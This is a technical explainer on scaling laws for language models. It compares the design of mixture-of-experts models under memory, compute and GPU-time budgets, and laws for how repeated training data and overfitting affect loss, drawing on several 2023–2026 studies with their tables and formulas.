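| Experts | Active parameters | Training tokens | Total parameters | Memory for parameters | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 5.7B | 29B | 5.7B | 11 GB | 2.35 |
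| 4 | 4.4B | 38B | 13B | 26 GB | 2.32 |
| 32 | 2.85B | 58B | 59B | 118 GB | 2.25 |

The law fits well, with a typical error of 0.0062 on the runs used for fitting and 0.0039 on the 30 lowest-loss runs, which the team held out. Fitting a separate Chinchilla law for each E gave a slightly lower error on the fitted runs (0.0059) and a slightly higher one on the held-out runs (0.0041), so the joint formula loses little accuracy by tying the constants together. The held-out error is somewhat optimistic because the team also used those runs to choose among candidate fits.

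Ludziejewski and colleagues compare dense and MoE models more fairly than Krajewski's study did, because they fitted a rule for the best learning rate. That rate falls as the number of active parameters or experts grows. With 32 experts, it is about 2.4 times lower than for a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

### How many experts fit in memory

By FLOPs alone the 32-expert model is the best of the three in the table, but its parameters would not fit on an 80 GB H100 GPU. Ludziejewski and colleagues therefore looked for the lowest loss at a given compute budget among models whose total size stays below a limit. They also counted the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens a model has already read and grows with the model's width and depth. For three common hardware set-ups, with 16,000 tokens in the cache, the law gives these best numbers of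 experts:

| Training budget (FLOPs) | 24 GB (one RTX 4090) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The best number of experts rises with memory and falls with compute. When memory caps the model's size, extra compute mostly goes to training on more tokens, which shrinks the data term until the size term makes up most of the reducible loss. The only way to reduce the size term within the same memory is to activate a larger share of the parameters, which means storing fewer experts. The lower rows are the least certain because the largest run in the study used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the last row extrapolates nearly 2,000-fold beyond that.

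The law also predicts that an MoE can beat a dense model with the same total number of parameters, contrary to the common view that MoEs waste memory. A test at 1.1 billion total parameters compared a dense model with MoEs of two and four experts, which have 709 million and 426 million active parameters. In one comparison at equal compute, the dense model trained on 8 billion tokens, the two-expert model on about 12.5 billion and the four-expert model on 20.7 billion. Over a range of compute budgets, both MoEs reached a lower loss, even where the dense model had passed its compute-optimal number of tokens. At inference, they also need 36% and 61% fewer FLOPs per token than the dense model and have smaller caches.

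Their rule of thumb is that an MoE with E experts, for E up to eight, beats a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens. The rule is cautious because it gives the MoE extra compute, which in the 1.1-billion example is about 30% more FLOPs for two experts and 55% more for four. The team did not extend the rule beyond eight experts because such models would train on several hundred tokens per active parameter, more than any run in the fit.

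Memory limits have also revived interest in looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. Looping adds compute without adding parameters, the reverse of what extra experts do. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) extends Ludziejewski's law to cover both, and its formula reduces to the earlier one for a single pass. In the paper's fit, each additional pass helps less than the last, but the gains continue for more passes in sparser models, possibly because the router can send a token to different experts on each pass. At equal training compute, a looped MoE with 1.3 billion total parameters matched an ordinary MoE with 2.9 billion on reasoning benchmarks. The looped model needs less memory but more compute per token at inference.

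### Equal parameters, compute and data

Ludziejewski's MoEs matched the dense model in memory and compute but trained on more text. In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested whether an MoE can still outperform a dense model when both also have the same amount of unique text. The team, from the Chinese company StepFun and several universities, trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion total parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion. They first searched for a good MoE design and chose one dense layer followed by MoE layers with a shared expert. They then varied the share of parameters that were active, keeping total size and compute the same. For the equal-data test, they trained the MoE on only the dense model's text, repeating it until the MoE had used the same compute.

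They measured loss on held-out text in bits per character. The MoEs in this table have 20% of their parameters active, the best share at both sizes:

| Total parameters | Model | FLOPs | Training tokens | Unique tokens | Loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Dense | 0.9 × 10²¹ | 65B | 65B | 0.4921 |
| 2B | MoE | 0.9 × 10²¹ | 299B | 299B | 0.4857 |
| 2B | Dense | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 114B | 114B | 0.4808 |
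| 7B | Dense | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 68B | 68B | 0.4736 |
| 7B | MoE | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 316B | 316B | 0.4543 |
| 7B | MoE, repeated text | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 316B | 68B | 0.4590 |
| 7B | Dense | 5.4 × 10²¹ | 130B | 130B | 0.4594 |

With equal parameters, compute and unique text, the 7-billion-parameter MoE clearly beat the dense model and roughly matched a dense one trained with nearly twice the compute. This advantage depends on the share of parameters that are active. At 2 billion parameters, the MoE did better only when that share was between about 15% and 48%.

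Both studies find that the MoE beats the dense model, and they roughly agree on the best design. For 6.5 billion total parameters and 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, Ludziejewski's law gives the lowest loss at four to eight experts, or about 19% to 35% active parameters. The law predicts a gain over the dense model of about 0.01 nats per token, while Li's measured gap at 7 billion parameters is about 0.05 nats, assuming four characters per token. Li's smaller experts and tuned design probably account for part of the difference. The dense baseline also matters, because at 7 billion parameters it had only about 10 tokens per parameter, half the Chinchilla rule of thumb. An MoE's main advantage at equal compute is that it can process more tokens, so it gains most against a dense model trained on too few. At 2 billion parameters, where the dense model had 30 tokens per parameter, the measured gap was only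 a third as large.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best active share is about 20% regardless of model size, whereas Abnar found that larger models should be sparser. Li's experiments don't settle the question, because the team raised compute almost exactly in proportion to model size. In Abnar's law, the best sparsity rises with model size but falls with compute, so the two effects may have cancelled out. The models also covered only a threefold range of sizes.

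If the number of tokens is fixed instead of the compute, the advantage of sparsity disappears. Li's team trained 7-billion-parameter MoEs on 130 billion tokens each and found that the loss fell steadily as the active share rose from 11% to 53%. The dense model trained on the same tokens did better still, at a much higher cost in compute. Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, found the same pattern in models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens. Their fit is

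L ∝ N_total^−0.052 · s^0.018 · E_all^0.005

where s is the number of experts divided by the number active and E_all is the number of experts. Doubling the total parameters lowers the loss by about 3.5%, and halving s lowers it by about 1.2%. For a developer whose limits are memory and the cost of running the model, they recommend filling the memory first and then activating as many experts per token as the running costs allow. The formula has no optimal sparsity, because it charges nothing for the extra training compute that active parameters use.

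### Paying for GPU time

Memory is only one of the costs that a FLOP count misses. A developer rents or owns a cluster for a certain number of days, and what matters is how much useful training it can do in that time. The standard measure is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the hardware's theoretical peak speed that goes into computation the model requires:

MFU = (6 × N_act × tokens per step) / (seconds per step × number of GPUs × peak FLOPs per second of one GPU)

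Waiting for data from other GPUs makes each step take longer and lowers MFU. Recomputing intermediate results to save memory does the same, because the extra operations take time but do not count as useful.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, built this measure into the choice of model. Their framework, MOSAIC, comes from Amazon and combines a scaling law with a model of training speed. They fitted the law to about 150 MoE runs with up to 79 billion total parameters. It extends Abnar's formula:

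L = a/N_total^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ · N_total^γ · G^η) + e

S is the share of parameters idle for each token, and G is the granularity. The third and fourth terms raise the loss as a model becomes sparser, and finer experts reduce the fourth. The typical error on the largest held-out runs was 0.0078. The data determine only β and η individually, because changes in the other constants can offset one another with almost no change in fit.

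Sarkar and colleagues first looked for the best sparsity under a FLOPs budget, with no limit on total size. The predicted loss fell all the way to the sparsest design they considered, which had 98.5% of its parameters idle. That optimum reflects the limit of their search, which went slightly beyond the sparsest run in the fit (98.1%). The formula does have a minimum at a higher sparsity, because its sparsity penalties grow without limit as S approaches 1. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and G = 4, the fitted constants place this minimum above 99%. No run in the fit was that sparse, and the team notes that testing the penalties would take models with about 99.9% of their parameters idle.

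The best sparsity changes when the budget is a fixed time on a cluster. Sarkar and colleagues considered 32 Nvidia B200 GPUs running for five days, which could perform about 3.1 × 10²² FLOPs at peak speed. Delivering 3.3 × 10²¹ useful FLOPs in that time requires an MFU of about 10.6%, and under their speed model no design with more than 96% of its parameters idle reaches it. The 98.5% design would therefore run out of time before finishing its planned tokens. When they gave each design only the tokens the cluster could process in five days, an intermediate sparsity had the lowest predicted loss, 0.031 nats below that of the 98.5% design.

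The speed model uses measured timings of matrix multiplications and of communication between GPUs, and it searches for the best way to divide the work. Its average error in predicting MFU was 9% to 13% on models with 0.7 to 18 billion active parameters. In one comparison on 512 GPUs, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful FLOP as the least sparse one.

A design can deliver more useful FLOPs or be sparser and still have a higher predicted loss. For 256 GPUs over 20 days, the design with the lowest predicted loss had 14.5 billion active parameters, left 95.6% of its parameters idle, and had a predicted MFU of 12.4%. Another design delivered 1.94 × 10²³ useful FLOPs, compared with 1.23 × 10²³ for the best one, but had a higher predicted loss because its fewer, wider experts used those FLOPs less effectively. Across clusters of 128 to 1,024 GPUs and periods of 10 to 40 days, the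 best share of idle parameters stayed between about 91.5% and 96.3% and did not rise or fall steadily with the budget. DeepSeek-V4's largest model, at about 97%, is just above that range.

The band is specific to B200 GPUs and to Sarkar and colleagues' training software. They expect faster software to change the best granularity, and lower communication overhead would presumably favour sparser models too. The search also relies on extrapolation, since the 20-day design would use about 150 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

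Amazon's team tested the predicted ranking on four models, which they chose for a budget of 64 GPUs for ten days and then trained beyond it:

| Predicted rank by loss | Total parameters | Active parameters | Idle share | G | Predicted MFU (fastest model = 1) | Measured MFU (fastest model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250B | 8.5B | 96.6% | 4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 126B | 5.6B | 95.6% | 8 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
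| 3 | 66B | 8.5B | 87.2% | 4 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 66B | 7.3B | 88.9% | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The measured speeds followed the predicted order, and the losses mostly did too. The model ranked third stayed ahead of the one ranked fourth throughout. Between the top two, the smaller model had the lower loss for most of training when loss was plotted against useful FLOPs, and the 250-billion model caught up only near 10²² FLOPs. When loss was plotted against hardware time, the 250-billion model took the lead much earlier because it ran about 1.2 times as efficiently. By the end, the gap between them on the FLOPs plot was no wider than the noise in the curves, and Sarkar and colleagues trained each design only once.

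These runs support the predicted ranking more strongly than the predicted best sparsity. None of the four models had an idle share near 98.5%, so the predicted advantage of 0.031 nats remains untested. The leading model was also the sparsest, and it ran closer to the speed of the fastest model than the speed model predicted. If the speed model makes the same error for other sparse designs, the best sparsity on a real cluster is higher than MOSAIC predicts.

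## Counting repeated tokens as a smaller amount of new data

The Chinchilla law counts every repeated token as new. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the law's count of training tokens with the effective data, the amount of new text that would give the same loss as the repeated text. Most later work on repetition builds on their law or argues against it. Their 2025 journal version has the same main findings.

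### How the law discounts repeats

The derivation assumes that each pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the pass before. The first pass is worth U tokens, the second (1 − δ)U, the third (1 − δ)²U, and so on. After R epochs the effective data is

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1)·U

The terms after the first form a geometric series, which adds up to

D′ = U · [1 + ((1 − δ)/δ) · (1 − (1 − δ)^(R−1))]

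Now write R* for the ratio (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is small, R* is close to 1/δ and 1 − δ is close to e^(−δ), so (1 − δ)^(R−1) is close to e^(−(R−1)/R*). Substituting both gives the law in its usual form:

D′ = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

If each pass is worth 75% as much as the one before, then δ = 0.25 and R* = 3. Five epochs on one unit of text are then worth 3.05 units by the exact sum and 3.21 by the approximation. This error matters little because the Chinchilla law raises D′ to a power of about 0.35, which shrinks the difference to 1.8%.

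With few repeats, R − 1 is much smaller than R* and the exponential is close to 1 − (R−1)/R*, so the formula reduces to D′ ≈ U × R = D. Repeated text then counts almost as much as new text. With many repeats, the exponential approaches zero and D′ approaches U(1 + R*), so repetition can add at most R* times the original text. If R* is 3, a hundred epochs count as no more than four times the original text.

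### Discounting excess parameters

Muennighoff's team treated model size the same way. In the Chinchilla law, growing a model from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the dataset holds a billion tokens or a single one. That cannot be right for a single token, since the extra 9 billion parameters have nothing left to learn from it. The team therefore defined N_U as the compute-optimal model size for U new tokens, which is about one parameter per 20 tokens, and discounted any parameters beyond it:

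N′ = N_U · [1 + R*_N · (1 − e^(−(N/N_U − 1)/R*_N))]

A model no larger than N_U keeps its full parameter count. The complete law is the Chinchilla formula with N′ and D′ in place of N and D:

L = 1.87 + 521/N′^0.353 + 1488/D′^0.353

The team took the five Chinchilla constants from a separate fit to 54 of Hoffmann's runs on C4, a filtered collection of web text. Holding these fixed, they fitted the two new constants to 182 of their own runs and got R* = 15.4 and R*_N = 5.3. With these values, four epochs on the same text count as 3.7 epochs of new text, 16 count as 10.6, and no number of epochs counts as more than 16.4. A model ten times larger than N_U counts as only 5.3 times larger.

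### Experiments at equal compute

The team trained more than 400 dense models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. To measure the value of repetition, they fixed a compute budget and set the model size and the number of training tokens to the compute-optimal values for it. They then trained the same model eight times with progressively less unique text, repeating it to reach the same total. At the largest budget, 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the model had 8.7 billion parameters and processed 178 billion tokens. In one run all of these were new, and in the others the model made between 2 and 44 passes over a smaller set.

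Each smaller set was a subset of the larger ones, and the team reshuffled the text after every epoch. Runs with the same budget therefore differed only in how much of the text was new. The team measured loss on held-out text because training loss is misleading here. It keeps falling as models memorise a small dataset that they repeat many times.

The 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the one trained on 178 billion new tokens. The team also tested the models on 19 language tasks and rescaled the scores so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100:

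| Epochs | 2.8B parameters, 55B training tokens | 4.2B parameters, 84B training tokens | 8.7B parameters, 178B training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| 7 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| 14 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| 44 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

The scores for the two smaller models are averages over five random seeds, and the scores for the largest model come from single runs. The differences are within the noise up to four epochs. Loss curves on OSCAR, a noisier web collection, followed the same pattern.

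### What "four epochs are nearly free" means

The four-epoch finding is that, with the same compute and the same model, sized for that compute, replacing three quarters of the new text with repeats barely raises the loss. Four epochs on a given text still take four times the compute of one, and the finding doesn't imply that training should stop at four. With the published constants, the 8.7-billion-parameter model's predicted loss is about 0.10 nats lower after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one.

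The finding is also weaker evidence about the value of a repeated token than it seems, because the data term makes up only about 0.16 nats of this model's predicted loss of 2.19. If each repeated token were worth just half a new one, the four-epoch run would have the equivalent of 2.5 passes of new text instead of four, but the change in the data term would raise the loss by only about 1.3%.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured that discount more directly. In their main experiment, they trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs, then calculated how much new text would have given a model of the same size the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones by four to five epochs. With 300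 tokens per parameter, it fell to half at about ten epochs. Even so, their fitted formula implies that, near the compute-optimal size, loss after four epochs is only about 0.01 bits per byte higher than with all-new text, consistent with Muennighoff's result.

The often-quoted limit of 16 epochs rests on weaker evidence. The equal-compute runs included 14 and 44 epochs but nothing in between, and the figure comes from adding the first epoch to the fitted constant of R* ≈ 15 extra epochs. At that point the repeated tokens are worth 63% of new ones on average, and one more epoch is worth about 37% of a new pass, so further repetition still helps, but less. By the formula, going from 16 to 32 epochs reduces the data term by about 10%, whereas doubling the amount of new text would reduce it by 22%.

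When compute is plentiful, far more repetition can also help on small datasets. In separate runs on 100 million unique tokens, a 146-million-parameter model did best at 59 epochs among the epoch counts tried. The best models for that dataset used about 7,000 times the compute of the one-epoch compute-optimal model and had less than half its loss. A model may therefore still improve substantially after its fourth epoch. Galactica's developers ended training after a small rise in validation loss at the start of the fifth epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that this was too early, because their largest models showed similar spikes when a new epoch began and the loss then kept falling.

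### Adding code and relaxing filters

Besides repeating data, the team tested two other ways to fill a token budget. The first was to replace part of the text with Python code. They trained 4.2-billion-parameter models on 84 billion tokens, with code making up 0% to 90% of the total. A model trained mostly on code predicts code well and English badly, so the team compared the models' scores on the 19 language tasks rather than their loss.

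The average score was 22.1 with no code, 23.8 with half code and 19.3 with 90% code. Much of the gain at half code came from bAbI, a test of keeping track of facts in short stories, where the score rose from 0 to 23.2. C4's creators had removed text that looked like code, which may have deprived the models of practice at such tracking. Without bAbI, the average was 23.4 with no code and 23.8 with half. Muennighoff's team concluded that code can double the supply of tokens without harming language ability. Results from the smaller model, with 2.8 billion parameters, support this less well. Its average fell from 20.9 to 19.9 at half code, or from 22.0 to 20.1 without bAbI.

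The team suggests doubling the data by adding code and then training for four epochs, which gives eight times as many tokens that should be about as good as new ones. The factor of eight comes from multiplying two separate results, and it assumes that adding code does not change how useful the data remain when repeated.

The other approach was to drop filters that discard text. A perplexity filter scores each document with a small language model trained on Wikipedia and keeps the documents that model predicts best. Keeping the top quarter of C4 left 44 billion tokens, which the team repeated for almost two epochs. The 4.2-billion-parameter model averaged 25.3 when trained on the filtered text and 22.2 on unfiltered text, so in this case improving the quality of the text helped more than adding new text. The 2.8-billion-parameter model scored almost the same on both (21.0 filtered, 20.9 unfiltered).

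Deduplication removed any document that shared 100 or more consecutive characters with another. The 4.2-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on the 21 billion tokens of C4 that remained, and its score fell to 20.5. On OSCAR, which contains more duplicates and noise, deduplication raised the score from 21.4 to 22.8. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore recommend filtering only noisy data. Each filtered configuration was run only once, and the unfiltered C4 scores varied by 1.4 points between seeds, so only the effect of perplexity filtering on C4 is clearly larger than the variation between seeds.

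### Why R* is not a universal constant

The R* value of 15.4 depends heavily on how the law is fitted. When Muennighoff's team discounted only repeated data and left the parameter count alone, R* fell to 2.9. When they used the exact geometric series for both discounts, the fit improved slightly (R² of 0.81 instead of 0.78), and δ for data was about 0.01, equivalent to an R* of about 95. The two discounts can substitute for each other because, in these runs, a model trained on less unique text also has more excess parameters. With the published constants, the full law predicts that four epochs raise the 8.7-billion-parameter model's loss by about 0.7%, close to the measured 0.5%. Nearly three quarters of the predicted increase comes from the parameter discount.

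Lovelace and colleagues refitted the data discount alone to several sets of runs:

| Runs | R* | Share of variation explained in multi-epoch runs |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff's C4 runs | 23.8 | 84% |
| FineWeb | 7.8 | 58% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 7.5 | 63% |
| FineWeb, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 95% |

Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every update, which discourages memorisation. Raising it tenfold nearly doubled R*, while changing the text from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu hardly affected it. With R* at 7.8, four epochs count as 3.5 passes of new text, close to the 3.7 from the original fit, but 16 epochs count as 7.6 instead of 10.6.

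The law also assumes that R* is the same for every dataset size. Yan, Wen and colleagues dispute this in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025). They proved that in linear regression, a much simpler model, repeated data are worth nearly as much as new data for a number of epochs that grows with the size of the dataset. They then trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters on 0.2 to 2 billion unique tokens for 100 epochs. For the first five or so epochs, repeated text was worth almost as much as new text. With one billion unique tokens, the effective data fell to 75% of the tokens processed after about 5.2 epochs, and this happened later with larger datasets. With R* = 15.4, the law would put that point at about 11 epochs. The runs used a constant learning rate, unlike most language-model training, so the exact number of epochs may not apply to other runs.

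*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* keeps the exponential formula but makes R* decrease as model size or unique tokens per parameter increases. With its fitted constants and 20 unique tokens per parameter, R* is about 14 for a 30-million-parameter model and 4 for a 600-million-parameter model. By extrapolation, the paper concludes that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained near the Chinchilla ratio.

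Chai and Xiong measured the opposite trend. Repeated tokens kept more of their value when there were more training tokens per parameter, and model size hardly mattered. They attribute the conflict to inferring effective data from a fitted law, because where the loss curve is flat, an error of a few thousandths of a bit per byte in the law greatly changes the result. The trend disappeared when they used a fitted law to infer the value of repeated tokens in their own runs. Their direct reading of the loss curves is more reliable for this purpose. It covers models of up to 361 million parameters, and a separate set of runs with up to 1 billion parameters was consistent with it.

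### What the formula cannot express

In Muennighoff's law, another epoch always increases the effective data, so the predicted loss can only fall or level off. But the loss of real models can rise. In the equal-compute experiments, the loss of models trained for 44 epochs rose partway through training, and the formula greatly underestimated their final loss.

The team knew about this and left most such runs out of the fit. They argued that predicting how far the loss would rise has little practical use, because a developer can always stop training early or use stronger regularisation (techniques such as weight decay that limit memorisation). A later variant included these runs, which increased the number fitted from 182 to 296. It let the exponents of the law shrink with repetition, which allows the loss to rise, but the team rejected it because it predicted that returns would diminish much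 more slowly than they did.

The gap matters to anyone choosing the number of epochs before training starts. Under the formula, a repeated run can never end worse than a single epoch on the same text, but about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with such an epoch did end worse. Lovelace's team addressed the problem by counting repeated tokens in full and adding a separate overfitting penalty to the loss.

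## When repetition raises the loss

Effective-data laws cannot describe a rising loss, so they fail once repetition starts to raise it. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that repetition raised the loss both with general pretraining text and in fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of text).

Fitting such a law to runs with heavy repetition also distorts the rest of the fit. In Chai and Xiong's grid of 175 runs, some repeated runs ended with a loss as much as 3.21 bits per byte higher than a single epoch on the same text. An effective-data law fitted to the whole grid could follow this rise only by exaggerating how strongly loss depends on data. Its exponent β was 1.04, compared with 0.19 when fitted to the one-epoch runs alone. As a result, its predictions were wrong even for unrepeated runs, such as 1.79 bits per byte for a small model that measured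 1.28. Its typical error was 13%, compared with 3% for a law with a separate penalty for repetition.

### An overfitting penalty

A model overfits when it learns details of its training text that do not carry over to new text. To measure the cost, Lovelace and colleagues used the Chinchilla law from their one-epoch runs to predict 81 repeated runs as if every token were new. The gap between the measured and predicted loss is the cost of repetition. For a given model and dataset it grew as a power of the number of extra epochs, and it grew faster for larger models and smaller datasets. Their simplest law adds one constant, P:

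L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P · (R − 1) · N/U

With one epoch, the last term, the penalty, is zero and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. With more epochs, each repeated token lowers the data term as much as a new token would, but it also adds to the penalty. The loss rises once the penalty grows faster than the data term shrinks.

A fuller version lets each quantity have its own exponent:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P · (R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ

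On FineWeb the fit gave δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64. Doubling the number of extra epochs multiplies the penalty by 3.2 (δ), doubling the model size multiplies it by 2.5 (κ), and doubling the unique tokens divides it by only 1.8 (γ). If model and dataset both double, the penalty therefore rises by about 40%, whereas in the one-constant law it would stay the same. P only sets the scale and trades off against the exponents, so its value has no meaning on its own.

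The team held the five Chinchilla constants fixed while fitting the penalty, so the penalty could not make up for a poor baseline. The share of variation (R²) that each law explained in the repeated runs was:

| Law | Constants added | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Muennighoff's C4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective data | 1 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| One-constant penalty | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
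| Four-constant penalty | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The one-constant penalty outperforms the effective-data law, which also has one constant, so the improvement comes from the form of the law. Adding Muennighoff's discount on excess parameters did not help on FineWeb because the fitted discount was negligible.

### Eight epochs on 200 million tokens

Take the model with 250 million parameters again, trained for eight epochs on 200 million unique tokens. Counting the repeats as new text gives the Chinchilla prediction of 3.07 nats. The effective-data law, with R* at 7.8, treats the 1.6 billion training tokens as 1.12 billion new ones. This raises the data term from 0.578 to 0.673 and the predicted loss to 3.17. The four-constant law leaves the data term at 0.578 and adds

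3.27 × 10⁻⁷ × 7^1.675 × (250,000,000 / 200,000,000^0.6355)^1.345 ≈ 0.135

for a predicted loss of 3.21. Lovelace's team put the uncertainty of this penalty at 0.014 nats, about a third of the gap between the last two predictions. The gap widens with more epochs:

| Epochs | Repeats counted as new | Effective data | One-constant penalty | Four-constant penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
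| 2 | 3.54 | 3.55 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 3.32 | 3.36 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 3.07 | 3.17 | 3.27 | 3.21 |
| 12 | 2.98 | 3.11 | 3.30 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 2.92 | 3.08 | 3.36 | 3.41 |

The laws' predictions stay within 0.1 nats of each other up to four epochs, so it is hard to distinguish the laws with short runs. At 16 epochs the predictions differ by up to half a nat. Under the effective-data law, another epoch always lowers the loss. Under the four-constant law, the loss is lowest just before the eighth epoch, and training for 16 epochs gives a worse model than training for four, with four times the compute. The one-constant penalty grows linearly, so it is too large for the first few epochs and too small by the sixteenth.

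### How well the constants transfer

The penalty depends much more on the training set-up than on the text. On FineWeb-Edu, P was only 5% lower than on FineWeb, and the exponents were close. Stronger weight decay cut P by about 70%. In Muennighoff's runs, which used another architecture and tokeniser, P was about eight times smaller than on FineWeb, and the exponent on extra epochs was 1.04, so the penalty grew almost in proportion to the number of extra epochs.

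These differences change how many epochs the law would recommend. Muennighoff's 146-million-parameter model did best at 59 epochs. With its C4 constants, the four-constant law predicts the lowest loss for that model at about 70 epochs, which is reasonably close. With the FineWeb constants, it predicts the lowest loss at between nine and ten. The form of the law carries over from one set-up to another, but a developer has to refit the constants.

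The FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu runs also stopped at 16 epochs, and the penalty has no upper limit, so the law may be inaccurate at much higher epoch counts. Lovelace and colleagues note that the law cannot represent double descent, in which a loss that has risen starts to fall again as models or training runs grow.

### What a repeated token is worth

A repeated run has two natural baselines. Comparing it with a single epoch on the same U tokens shows how much the extra epochs helped. Comparing it with a single epoch on D new tokens, which takes the same compute, shows how much better the model would have been with new text. Studies that use different baselines can seem to disagree about the same runs, so Chai and Xiong measured both for each model size.

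They express the gain as the value of a repeated token:

value = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

U_eq is the amount of new text that would give the same loss in a single epoch as the repeated text. The average value of a repeated token is 1 if repeats are as good as new text and 0 if they add nothing. In the running example, the four-constant law predicts the loss that 0.98 billion new tokens would give, so the average value is (0.98 − 0.2) / (1.6 − 0.2), or 0.56. Repeated tokens in the last epoch are worth less than this average.

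With only 5 training tokens per parameter, the value that Chai and Xiong estimated from their measured one-epoch runs fell from about 0.9 after two epochs to zero or below after eight. With 300 tokens per parameter, it fell only to about 0.65. The two-epoch values are the least precise because the losses at that point differ by little more than the noise between runs.

They define the cost as the excess loss, which is the loss of the repeated run minus that of a run on D new tokens. In the grid it followed

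excess loss ≈ 0.0203 · z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1) · N/U

This formula explained 96% of the variation among the runs whose excess loss was above the noise. The variable z is the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter, the same quantity as in the one-constant penalty. Since the exponent is close to 1, the two laws have nearly the same form, although the studies used different text, tokenisers and optimisers. The parameter count N has to include the embedding table. Leaving it out creates an apparent effect of model size, because the table makes up 53% of the smallest model's parameters but only 15% of the largest's.

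The two studies agree less closely on how much repetition raises the loss. In the running example z is 8.75, which gives an excess loss of 0.21 bits per byte, or roughly 0.57 nats per token if a token averages four bytes. That is four times the penalty from the four-constant law. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which probably explains much of the difference. Their optimiser, Muon, also accounts for some of it. In a test at one model size, the more common AdamW gave 20% to 25% less excess loss than Muon at 8 to 32 epochs.

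It is also unsettled whether model size affects the loss increase from repetition other than through z. The grid results could be fit without a further size term. In other runs on mixed text, repetition raised the loss less for larger models at the same z, whereas in the FineWeb fit it raises the loss more for larger models.

### The critical epoch count

The critical epoch count, R_c, is the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as new ones. In Chai and Xiong's grid it followed

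R_c ≈ 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

The formula matches the 35 measured points with a typical error of 8%, though most of those points come from single runs. For the running example, with 6.4 training tokens per parameter, the formula gives about 4 epochs, so 8 epochs is well past that point.

The number of repeats rises with the budget because the advantage of new text shrinks slowly, while the penalty for repeating text shrinks fast. In the one-epoch runs, the data-dependent part of the loss falls roughly as D^−0.19. The excess loss from repetition falls roughly in proportion to unique tokens per parameter. Repetition therefore adds little to the loss when a model has plenty of text per parameter.

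R_c is not the best place to stop, since tokens worth less than half a new one can still lower the loss. To find the actual minimum, Chai and Xiong trained eight models on the same 1 billion unique tokens for up to 32 epochs, and the three smallest for up to 64. Those three showed no clear upturn. The other five did, and the four-constant law with its FineWeb constants predicts similar turning points:

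| Model size | Epochs at lowest loss, measured | Epochs at lowest loss, four-constant law |
|---|---|---|
| 127M | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| 252M | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| 511M | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 1B | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 2B | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The agreement is good, considering that the constants were fitted to another group's models, which had at most about 500 million parameters in the runs on repeated data. It also suggests that the turning point transfers better than the size of the penalty, at least between these two set-ups.

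The loss starts rising sooner for larger models here because the amount of unique text is fixed, so z grows with N. In another experiment, the unique text grew with the model, at 2.5 tokens per parameter. As models grew from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for web text and fell from 3.1 to 2.5 for computer code. Larger models therefore need markedly fewer epochs only when the amount of unique text stays fixed.

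### A study that found the opposite trend

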